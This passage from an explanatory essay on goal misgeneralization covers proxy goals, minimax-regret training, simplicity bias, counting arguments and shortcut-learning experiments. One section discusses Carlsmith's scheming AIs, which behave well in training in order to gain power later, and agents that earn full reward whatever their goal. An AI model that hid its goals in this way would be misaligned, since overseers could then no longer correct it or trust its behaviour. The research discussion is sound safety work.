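These results assume that we know how the agent turns its reward into actions, for instance by always choosing the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They explain behaviour using a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. An agent that walks past a blue cross to reach a red ball may want red things, but it may instead want crosses and fail to recognise blue ones, or hate red things and always pick the worst available action.

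We can't tell whether an agent loves crosses or hates them by choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward, and they find three useless explanations that are about as short as any. In the first, the agent wants nothing and follows its policy regardless. In the second, the reward is 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and the planner greedily collects it. The third reverses the second, with a reward of −1 for following the policy and a planner that seeks the lowest reward. The same reversal turns any sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length.

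This holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the useless ones. Their reasons are that human biases are complicated, that judgements of rationality vary between people and cultures, and that nobody has found a formula despite centuries of trying. These reasons are weak. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, and the fact that physicists haven't completed their theories doesn't show that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

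Armstrong and Mindermann write about how a machine could infer what humans want, but the same problem affects anyone who claims to have observed a composite proxy. An agent that reliably seeks red crosses and occasionally goes to a blue ring may have a composite goal, or it may see poorly. Watching it in more mazes may not settle which. Researchers also need evidence about its abilities, such as a separate test of whether it can tell the two objects apart.

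### Proxies that almost fit

The count of goals in the maze excluded every goal that lost any reward in training. Real training doesn't reach perfection, so goals that lose only a little reward may also survive.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example. An environment has two states, the true reward is 1 for being in the second, and the candidate reward is the opposite. In one version of the environment, the agent's actions have no effect, so the candidate fits its behaviour perfectly. In another, a single action has a slight effect, and the candidate fits almost perfectly. The two versions together would identify the true reward if we knew the agent's behaviour exactly, but with even a small error, the opposite reward also fits. An agent optimising that reward would then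 do very badly in a third version, where it can choose to stay in the second state. The paper also proves that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies near-fits that arise in training. Here a level is one layout of an environment. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the highest possible true reward. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

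Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. The total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training is assumed to find some policy within ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, one of the policies that training might find pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than β × C short of the best true reward there.

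The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α at 1 per cent, ε at 2 per cent, β at 90 per cent and C at 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

The theorem establishes only that such a policy is possible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of it. But it also shows that the halving in the maze overstated how many goals training rules out. If each of the 11 other objects appears as a distractor in 0.1 per cent of levels, an agent that wrongly chased all of them would lose at most 1.1 per cent of the average reward. If training tolerates a loss of 2 per cent, all 2,048 goals remain compatible with it, even though it has included every object.

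The second theorem concerns a different training method, *minimax regret*. A policy's *regret* in a level is the gap between its reward and the best achievable reward there. An adversary picks levels to maximize the policy's regret, and training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as small as possible. If the agent neglects the true goal in some rare kind of level, the adversary picks more levels of that kind.

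Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. When the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the optimum is zero and a policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture. The guarantee weakens if part of the level is hidden, because there may be no single policy that is best in every level that looks the same to the agent.

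An adversary that simply minimised reward would be unsuitable because it could choose levels that nobody can solve, as it did in experiments. In one maze environment, walls blocked the way to the goal in about 80 per cent of the levels it selected for most training mixtures.

### Three mazes with a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three environments, each a maze of 13 by 13 cells with a mouse as the agent. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. When they sampled levels at random from the mixture, as ordinary training does, the agents needed roughly these shares to learn the true goal:

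| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than lacking skill. Others had found that 2 per cent of varied levels was enough in CoinRun, a platform game, so there is no universal threshold.

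In the dish environment, the threshold depended on how prominent the proxy was. The agent's input normally encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the researchers encoded both once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Longer training helped a little. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1 per cent of the training levels, agents gradually stopped chasing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents given 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods.

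Those methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also made small edits to stored levels. In the corner environment, every regret-based method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10 per cent. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it each level's exact best score. It was then robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

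In practice, nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers estimate regret by comparing the agent's recent score with its highest score so far in that level. This failed badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling. A distinguishing level there has 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, and the estimated regret stays low however poorly it plays. Some agents in the corner environment also handled particular cheese positions badly after otherwise successful training.

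### Proxies that nobody has listed

The corner and the dish are simple correlates. The proxy for keys and chests is an additive composite, since it assigns separate values to keys and chests. In one way it is simpler than the intended goal, under which a key is worth collecting only if there is a chest left to open. None of the three is the kind of intricate, arbitrary composite that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

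In theory this does not matter, because the proof of the second theorem never uses the proxy. The guarantee therefore covers every proxy, including composites that no one has imagined. Designers need a source of levels that includes the situations the agent will face, but they don't need a list of things it might wrongly value. When training included no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

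They also need the reward in those levels to be correct, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. This is hard to guarantee when the reward comes from a reward model. An adversary that searches for large gaps between achieved and achievable reward could fill the store with odd situations in which the reward model is wrong, and training would then thoroughly teach the agent the error.

Interactive composites are also hard to catch in training. Suppose a proxy departs from the intended goal only when 20 binary features take one particular combination. A generator that sets each feature by tossing a fair coin produces that combination in about one level in a million, ten times rarer than the rarest case in the mouse experiments. Small edits to other levels rarely help find it, because regret doesn't rise until all 20 features are in place. By contrast, an agent that pursues red things when it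 should pursue crosses goes wrong in a large share of randomly varied levels. Varied training therefore removes simple proxies first and the most intricate interactive ones last. An intricate proxy also causes trouble just as rarely after training, unless the agent moves to a setting where the critical combination is common or someone searches for it.

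## Which objectives training favours

Many goals, such as the 2,048 in the red-cross maze, can earn the full reward in training, but training is not equally likely to produce each of them. A network's parameters determine its *function* (its output for every possible input), and many parameter settings produce the same function. If one function corresponds to far more settings than another, training should reach it more often, other things being equal.

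### Some functions fill more of parameter space

A single artificial neuron is simple enough to analyse by hand. Suppose it has two inputs, colour (1 for red, −1 otherwise) and shape (1 for a cross, −1 otherwise). It multiplies each by a weight, adds a third number, and approaches the object if the total is positive. If we draw all three numbers at random between −1 and 1, the neuron follows the rule "approach red things" with probability 1/12 and "approach only red crosses" with probability 1/16. No choice of the three numbers produces the rule "approach things that are red or cross-shaped but not both".

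Training would keep only the settings that approach red crosses, which leaves seven rules. Three are simple rules that ignore at least one feature (approach everything, approach red things, approach crosses), and each has probability 1/6. The other four are compos
ites that use both features, and each has probability 1/8. Each simple rule is more likely than each composite, but the four composites together are as likely as the three simple rules together.

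In larger networks, randomly drawn parameters produce some functions far more often than others. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with ten layers and seven binary inputs. Seven binary inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which functions appeared. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones and calculated how well the string compresses. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved it. Valle-Pérez and Louis, two of the co-authors, had reported the same pattern in 2018.

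This probability, before any training, is the network's *prior*. To test how much it matters, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, but ordinary networks did well on the other half when the target function was simple. They then weakened the bias towards simple functions by widening the range of starting weights, and performance on simple targets became much worse. Even in the weakened networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they were more probable.

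The two networks also made different errors. The function that the ordinary network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakened network typically learned something more complex. If agents behave similarly, their most common mistake should be to leave out a feature, which produces a simple correlate.

Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the sizes of regions in parameter space and how much from gradient descent. Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until a network fit up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Other researchers, using far more data, found that most weight settings that fit the data generalised about as well as trained networks or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images, and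 found that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This suggests that with more data, the outcome depends more on the architecture's prior and less on the details of the optimiser. It is unclear whether the data that shape an agent's goals count as plentiful or scarce, because the agent may see many training rooms but very few that distinguish its goal from a proxy.

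### The counting argument and its parody

A common argument for expecting unintended goals leaves out the prior. Carlsmith gives one version in the report *Scheming AIs*, which is about AIs that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas an AI that earns high reward for other reasons needs a fairly specific one. In this sense there are more possible schemers, so on this argument, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a more general version, in which unintended goals arise because there are many ways to perform well in training.

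*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific on new inputs, whereas one that has only memorised its training data can give any output on them. There are more ways to memorise, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that fail on everything new. One of the paper's examples is a network trained on 992 sums of two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training sums has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong, yet the trained network learned to generalise.

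Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an added reward for poor performance on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalised.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every orientation a die could have in the air, we would predict that dice often come to rest on a corner.

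*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to make a similar point, that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

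A commenter on that essay argued that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of sampling them. The essay's author replied that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection easily produces legged animals. When selection is strong, the rarity of an outcome among the possibilities is weak evidence that it won't occur.

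### Counting with weights

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", replied to Belrose and Pope that they had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. If we count functions, there is only one way to learn the line and a great many ways to memorise the points. But a short program that draws the line leaves room for comments and other useless additions, and every padded version still draws the line, so more programs draw the line than memorise the points. On this view, a proper counting argument predicts that networks generalise, though it may still predict unintended goals.

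Hubinger agreed that counting functions directly does not work. He said he would be happy to count settings of a real network's parameters instead, but that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it. His reply therefore keeps the form of the counting argument but does not provide the counts it needs.

Belrose and Pope extend their parody to simplicity, arguing that a network that has memorised its data could output a constant everywhere else, and that nothing is simpler than a constant. This version is weaker because such a network also has to store the 992 training sums, which takes much more information than the rule for addition. A fair comparison has to include everything the network needs to produce its behaviour, both in training and outside it.

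In later comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", since a simpler specification leaves more bits free to vary. Zack Davis, a critic of the counting argument who also regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous, asked what counting adds once the possibilities have been weighted. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that unintended goals have most of the weight under any plausible prior. Davis replied that the same reasoning would rule out image classifiers and chatbots, which often generalise as their makers want.

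The single-neuron example shows how both sides can be partly right. After training on red crosses, the intended rule, "approach crosses", has a probability of 1/6, and the unintended rules share the other 5/6. Although most of the weight is on unintended rules, the four composites hold only 1/2 of the total, and two simple rules hold 1/3. Adding a rewarded blue cross and an unrewarded red ball to the training would change these probabilities completely.

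Byrnes adds a case in which more data would not help. A capable agent that understands its training could earn full reward whatever its goal, because good behaviour would serve almost any long-term goal. Training rewards could then no longer favour one goal over another, so the agent's goal would depend only on the prior and the history of training. He accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if such agents are not a realistic possibility.

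### One composite against all of them

The neuron's four composites matched three simple rules only because there were several of them, and the same can happen on a much larger scale. Suppose that a simple objective takes K bits to describe and that the prior gives each objective a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. A composite that needs k extra bits has a weight of 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺ᵏ⁾, so it is 2ᵏ times less likely than its simple core. With 10 extra bits, it is 1,024 times less likely. But 10 bits can specify up to 1,024 different additions, and 1,024 such composites are together as likely as the core.

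The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, while the probability of each falls as 2⁻ᴷ. Mingard and colleagues found that these two effects nearly cancelled in their ordinary networks, so the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly constant. Training runs from different random starting points also converged on many different functions. The single most likely function can therefore be simple even if most runs converge on other functions.

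When descriptions can be any length, composites can do little better than equal weight at a given length. A commenter on Bushnaq's post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* points out that the number of programs grows exponentially with length. Their probabilities must therefore fall at least exponentially, or they would add up to more than 1.

2ᵏ is also only an upper limit on the number of composites, because many additions change nothing. Bushnaq pads a 1,000-bit program to 2,000 bits with code that never runs. There are nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to do this, and all of them produce the same output, so they are copies of the simple program. If every program below some maximum length were equally likely, these copies alone would strongly favour simple behaviour. Under a prior that already penalises length, they add very little to the advantage of simple behaviour, and complex programs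 can be padded too.

To see how this affects goals, return to the maze with 12 kinds of object, in which training includes only red crosses. Take "seek everything red" as the core. Allow any of the other 11 kinds to be an exception, where the agent does the opposite of what the core rule says, and let each exception cost a fixed number of bits. The chance that the learned goal contains at least one exception is then:

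| Cost of each exception | Weight of a goal with one given exception, relative to the core | Chance of at least one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 99.95% |
| 4.46 bits | 1/22 | 39% |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1% |

The first row is the pure counting argument, in which all 2,048 goals are equally likely. In the second, each exception takes 3.46 bits to specify which of the 11 kinds it concerns, plus one bit to say that there is an exception. The core is still by far the most likely single goal, at 61 per cent, but the composites together account for the other 39 per cent. In the third row, the composites' combined probability is very small.

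Increasing the number of kinds to a million barely changes the second result. There are many more possible exceptions, but each now takes 20 bits to name, so the chance of at least one is still 39 per cent. The chance depends mainly on the overhead, which is the number of bits an exception takes beyond those needed to name it. If the overhead rises from 1 bit to 10, the chance drops to about 0.1 per cent.

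Most of those exceptions would never affect anything. An agent that meets only 1,000 of the million kinds has about a 0.05 per cent chance of meeting an exception, even with the overhead at one bit. Training also removes exceptions that apply to many inputs. In the approximation that Mingard and colleagues use, a function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. A function that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs fits 64 examples about 4 per cent of the time, while one that is wrong on a single input in a million almost always fits them.

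### What an interaction costs

Nobody has measured this overhead for the goals of a large network. Results on simple functions suggest that it depends on the kind of composite. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) explains that we can write any function of binary inputs as a weighted sum of products of those inputs. With r for colour and c for shape, each either 1 or −1, two of the objectives for the red cross become:

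Separate weights: 0.5 + 0.3r + 0.2c

Only red crosses: 0.25 + 0.25r + 0.25c + 0.25rc

The *degree* of a composite is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. It is 1 for the additive composite and 2 for the interactive one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* reports earlier findings that many kinds of network are biased towards low degree. Other things equal, this bias should favour additive composites over interactive ones, and interactions between few inputs over interactions between many.

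Some interactions are much harder to learn than others of the same degree. Parity, which depends on whether an odd or even number of features is present, is a single product with no simpler terms. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to learning parity, because there are no lower-order correlations for the network to learn first. A network can learn "only red crosses" in stages, first learning that red things and crosses tend to be good, and then adding the interaction. We should therefore expect training to produce interactive composites that build on features useful by themselves, and very few whose features matter only in combination.

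A general bias towards compact networks does not rule out context-dependent goals. Turner has discussed an agent rewarded whenever it makes a person smile. He was 80 per cent confident that it is very hard to train an agent to value only familiar quantities, such as diamonds or happy people, and not oddities such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. John Wentworth objected that training favours compact solutions, and that a few simple objectives combined with a general problem-solver are more compact than a large collection of context-dependent responses. He guessed that human values come from tens of simple proxies and that an AI would have fewer.

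Another participant replied that a network can be compact and still have many goals if a single mechanism generates a suitable goal for each situation. That seems right, since a rule such as "want whatever earned reward in situations like this one" is short, but the goals it produces could form a long and intricate list.

### Simple in whose terms?

All these calculations assume a way of measuring complexity. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" just means "more probable in advance". If half the suspects in a murder are men, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so we could call it simpler. But we could know that training favours simple goals in this sense without knowing anything about which goals those are. A substantive claim needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the probabilities.

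Carlsmith discusses two such measures. One is the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a programming language, which depends on the language chosen. The other is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He considers the experiments with compressed strings more substantive than the general theorems, because the experimenters did not derive the compression measure from the network.

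A goal that looks like a bizarre composite to us can be a simple correlate of reward in the network's own features, and a goal that looks simple to us can be a composite. Suppose that a network has one feature for "red" and another for "matched", which is active when an object is both red and cross-shaped or neither. "Seek matched things" then uses a single feature, though it looks absurd to a human because the agent would want red crosses and blue balls but not blue crosses. "Seek crosses" requires an interaction between the two features, because a cross is either a matched red thing or an unmatched thing of another colour. Both goals fit training on red crosses perfectly.

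The functions that are simple for a network may not be the ones that people would call simple. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that a network's simplicity bias can change with the choice of activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its total input. It also identifies simplicity bias as a cause of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to accompany the right answer.

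A 2025 online exchange over an allegory for the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was largely about which objectives training favours. In the allegory, a designer draws a teal shape, which stands for the training data, and training grows a black shape, the AI. Many different black shapes pass the same test, and most of them look nothing like what the designer had in mind. Davis objected that the allegory treats all the black shapes as equally good candidates, however complicated they are, even though networks are biased towards simple functions. In his view, a defender has to explain why the simplest function that fits would be the wrong one.

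A defender of the allegory replied that the result could look weird and complex to us yet have an underlying simplicity that we don't recognise. Davis agreed that this can happen, citing Ilyas and colleagues' finding that image classifiers often rely on patterns that predict the right label but make no sense to people. But he rightly regarded it as a different problem from the one in the allegory. If the network follows a simple rule in unfamiliar features, someone who studied those features could predict the outcome, whereas if many black shapes are equally likely, even someone who understood the network perfectly could not.

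Language models complicate the comparison because they already have many human concepts when reinforcement learning begins. Carlsmith estimates how much of a model's capacity it takes to turn one of these concepts into a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could serve as goals, pointing to one of them takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He infers that choosing a simpler goal would free up very little capacity.

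By the same estimate, adding a second concept to a goal takes about 50 bits. Whether that is a lot depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most compelling that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work that earns reward, and on that account the 50 or so parameters needed for the second concept are negligible. Under a 2⁻ᴷ prior, however, 50 extra bits make any particular composite about 10¹⁵ times less likely than its core. But there are also about 10¹⁵ possible second concepts, so composites as a group could still be competitive with the core if most of them fit the training rewards.

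### What the network learns first

A prior over finished networks doesn't account for the order in which a network learns. Each step of gradient descent modifies the existing network, so if early learning persists, the final network can be more complicated than the simplest one that would do well throughout training.

Suppose an agent first trains in rooms where every cross is red and learns to approach red things. The designer then adds rooms with blue crosses. The agent misses reward there, so training adds a second tendency, to approach crosses. The agent now approaches anything that is red or cross-shaped. Approaching only crosses would earn the same reward using one feature, but if no red ball ever appears, the agent never loses reward for its attraction to red. Because the red crosses came first, the agent ends up with a composite objective that a simplicity prior alone would disfavour.

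A successful proxy also reduces the pressure to replace it. If the proxy already earns 90 per cent of the possible reward, only the remaining 10 per cent can reinforce anything better, and if it earns all of the reward, there is no such pressure. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour also determines what data it sees, so an agent that never approaches a certain kind of object may never learn how much reward that object gives.

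Mingard and colleagues provide some evidence against strong path dependence. Their calculation used only the prior and the fit to the data, not the route that training took, yet it predicted the main pattern in 1,000 training runs for each target. But each network learned from a fixed set of examples. None went through a sequence of tasks or gathered its own data, the settings where the argument for path dependence is strongest.

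In the 2025 exchange, Davis also disputed the book's suggestion that repeating the training of a powerful AI might produce different preferences each time. He cited Draxler and colleagues, who found that continuous paths of good solutions connect the results of separate training runs, and Moschella and colleagues, who found that separately trained models can share representations without further training. These results make training look more regular than one might expect, but they do not settle what happens to goals. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data and represent the world in the same way, yet pursue different things in a new situation.

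The two views predict different kinds of strange goal. Carlsmith says that if training selects very strongly for simplicity, and the path training takes doesn't affect the result, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal available. If that were "maximise hydrogen", an agent trained to collect gold coins would want hydrogen, even though hydrogen had played no part in its training. He doubts this, and notes that human goals are related to reproduction in a much more understandable way. If early learning persists, the odd parts of an agent's goal should come from things that once helped it earn reward, such as the colour of the first crosses it saw.

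## Experiments on which features networks learn

Researchers can test these ideas about simplicity and learning order on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. When several features predict the right answer in training, as red and cross-shaped both did in the training rooms, these tests can show which of them the network's output comes to depend on. They cannot show what an agent would value, because a classifier takes no actions and pursues no goals.

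In shortcut learning, a network relies on an easy cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions networks that detected grass instead of cows, and a metal token instead of pneumonia. Both shortcuts are simple correlates. The experiments below test when a network relies on one such feature, when it blends several, and when it learns an interaction between features.

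### Two features that are useless alone

Suppose a network has to output 1 if an object is red or cross-shaped but not both, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this rule *exclusive or*:

| Object | Red? | Cross? | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Red ball | Yes | No | 1 |
| Blue cross | No | Yes | 1 |
| Blue ball | No | No | 0 |

The correct output is 1 for half of the red objects and half of the blue ones, so colour alone predicts it no better than chance. The same is true of shape, but colour and shape together determine the correct output.

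Exclusive or is the clearest case of an interactive composite. The test from the red cross example gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, where an additive composite would give 0. In the earlier notation, exclusive or is 0.5 − 0.5rc. Unlike "only red crosses", it has no separate term for either feature, so it is the two-feature case of parity.

### When one feature is easier than the others

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained five-layer networks on inputs that contained an easy feature and a hard one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A single layer could compute the easy feature from one half of the list, but computing the hard feature from the other half required an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's reliability from 50 to 100 per cent. To see which feature a network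 was using, they tested it on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label.

When the easy feature was unreliable, the network used the hard one, so ordinary training can produce an interactive feature. But when the easy feature was right 80 per cent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was still more reliable.

The same researchers also trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour dominated the network's internal representations. Shape likewise dominated texture when those two were equally predictive. This ranking matched how easily a simple readout could recover each feature from the untrained network. In some layers, training on colour and shape together made shape harder to recover than it had been before training.

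Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference for simple features. They trained networks on data in which each feature was enough to predict every label. A single threshold on the simplest feature separates the two classes. In the complex features, called slabs, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds. After training, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples to remove its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together did not affect it. This held even when the data had 249 complex features and one simple one.

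Another version of the test used pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Several standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on that task alone. In a separate experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95 per cent of the time, while the seven-band features always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 per cent.

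This counts against the idea that a learner will pick up every correlate of its training signal, as in the barn-painting robot example, because these networks relied on only one of 250 usable correlates. However, Shah and colleagues deliberately made the features very unequal in difficulty, and a slab is a complicated function of one feature, not an interaction between several.

### Availability against predictive value

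In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that earlier experiments had often mixed. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They gave networks a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, then made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale in the input.

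Because neither feature is perfect, the statistically best classifier uses both. In their set-up, if the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time, the best classifier is a weighted sum that gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. The researchers measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the best classifier does. Linear networks showed little excess reliance, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and extra depth increased it. When the shortcut was available enough, a network could rely mainly on it, even though it was less predictive than the core feature.

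Their theory gives a formula for the trade-off in a wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. The more predictive the feature, the larger μ is. A shortcut that is right 85 per cent of the time overtakes the feature that is right 90 per cent of the time once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times as large. A shortcut that is right only 60 per cent of the time needs about five times the scale. The derivation uses several approximations, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and don't predict what a particular network will do.

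Size has a similar effect in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, an image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. The mouse agents that chased a dish seem to be a related case, because their input encoded the dish's position six times.

Networks sometimes blend features instead of settling on one. A blend scores better when each feature is imperfect, and its proportions can be odd, reflecting something as irrelevant as an object's size on the screen. This is some evidence that networks can learn composite proxies, though mostly additive ones, since the best rule in this experiment was a weighted sum.

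*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the true label, because measured availability rises with that correlation. It also found more than one shortcut in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the species' habitat. One was that most of the birds were land birds. The paper's measure of availability could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another, so a study that finds one shortcut may have missed others.

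### Which of several equal cues wins

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. In one data set of simple figures, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together in training. The test pictures contained every combination of these cues, so the researchers could measure how well each network's answers matched each cue.

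Colour ranked first in all three architectures, including a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. In the transformer and a plain feedforward network, accuracy was near 100 per cent for colour and about 33 per cent, which is chance level, for every other feature. The third network also learned size, shape and orientation to some extent. Ten runs from different random starting points gave much the same ranking.

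To measure each cue's complexity, the researchers looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn to classify by it:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

They also took networks that already classified by shape, size or orientation, randomly changed their parameters, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. The larger the changes, the more the retrained networks classified by colour. This fits the view that simple functions take up more of parameter space.

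In photographs of faces, ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. Networks relied on them in that order, but none of the three fully explained the networks' perfect training performance. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

A composite of the labelled cues could produce the same pattern. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among three two-valued cues. It is always right when the cues agree, as they did in training, but over all eight combinations it matches each cue only 75 per cent of the time. Scoring the cues one at a time therefore cannot distinguish a vote from a hidden cue, but examining the network's answer to each combination would help.

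### How one feature starves another

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain why a network may never learn a second useful feature. Most classifiers train on *cross-entropy loss*, a penalty that is large for confident mistakes and close to zero for confident correct answers. In a task with two classes, let m be the network's score in favour of the right answer. The strength with which an example pushes that score up is 1/(1 + eᵐ). The mechanism then works as follows:

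1. At first the network is undecided, so m is near 0 and every example pushes with a strength of about 0.5.
2. The strongest feature responds fastest, and m rises on all the examples that contain it.
3. Once m reaches 4, each of those examples pushes with a strength of only 0.018, about 28 times less than at the start.
4. A weaker feature in the same examples depends on that same push, so it almost stops growing, although it predicts the label as well as ever.

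They prove that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. To counter this, they penalise large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning.

They tested it on handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the test pictures. A standard network scored 23.7 per cent on the test, and one with the penalty scored 68.4 per cent. Random errors in the labels limited the highest achievable score to 75 per cent. They tuned the method using the test conditions, so the result shows what it can do in favourable circumstances.

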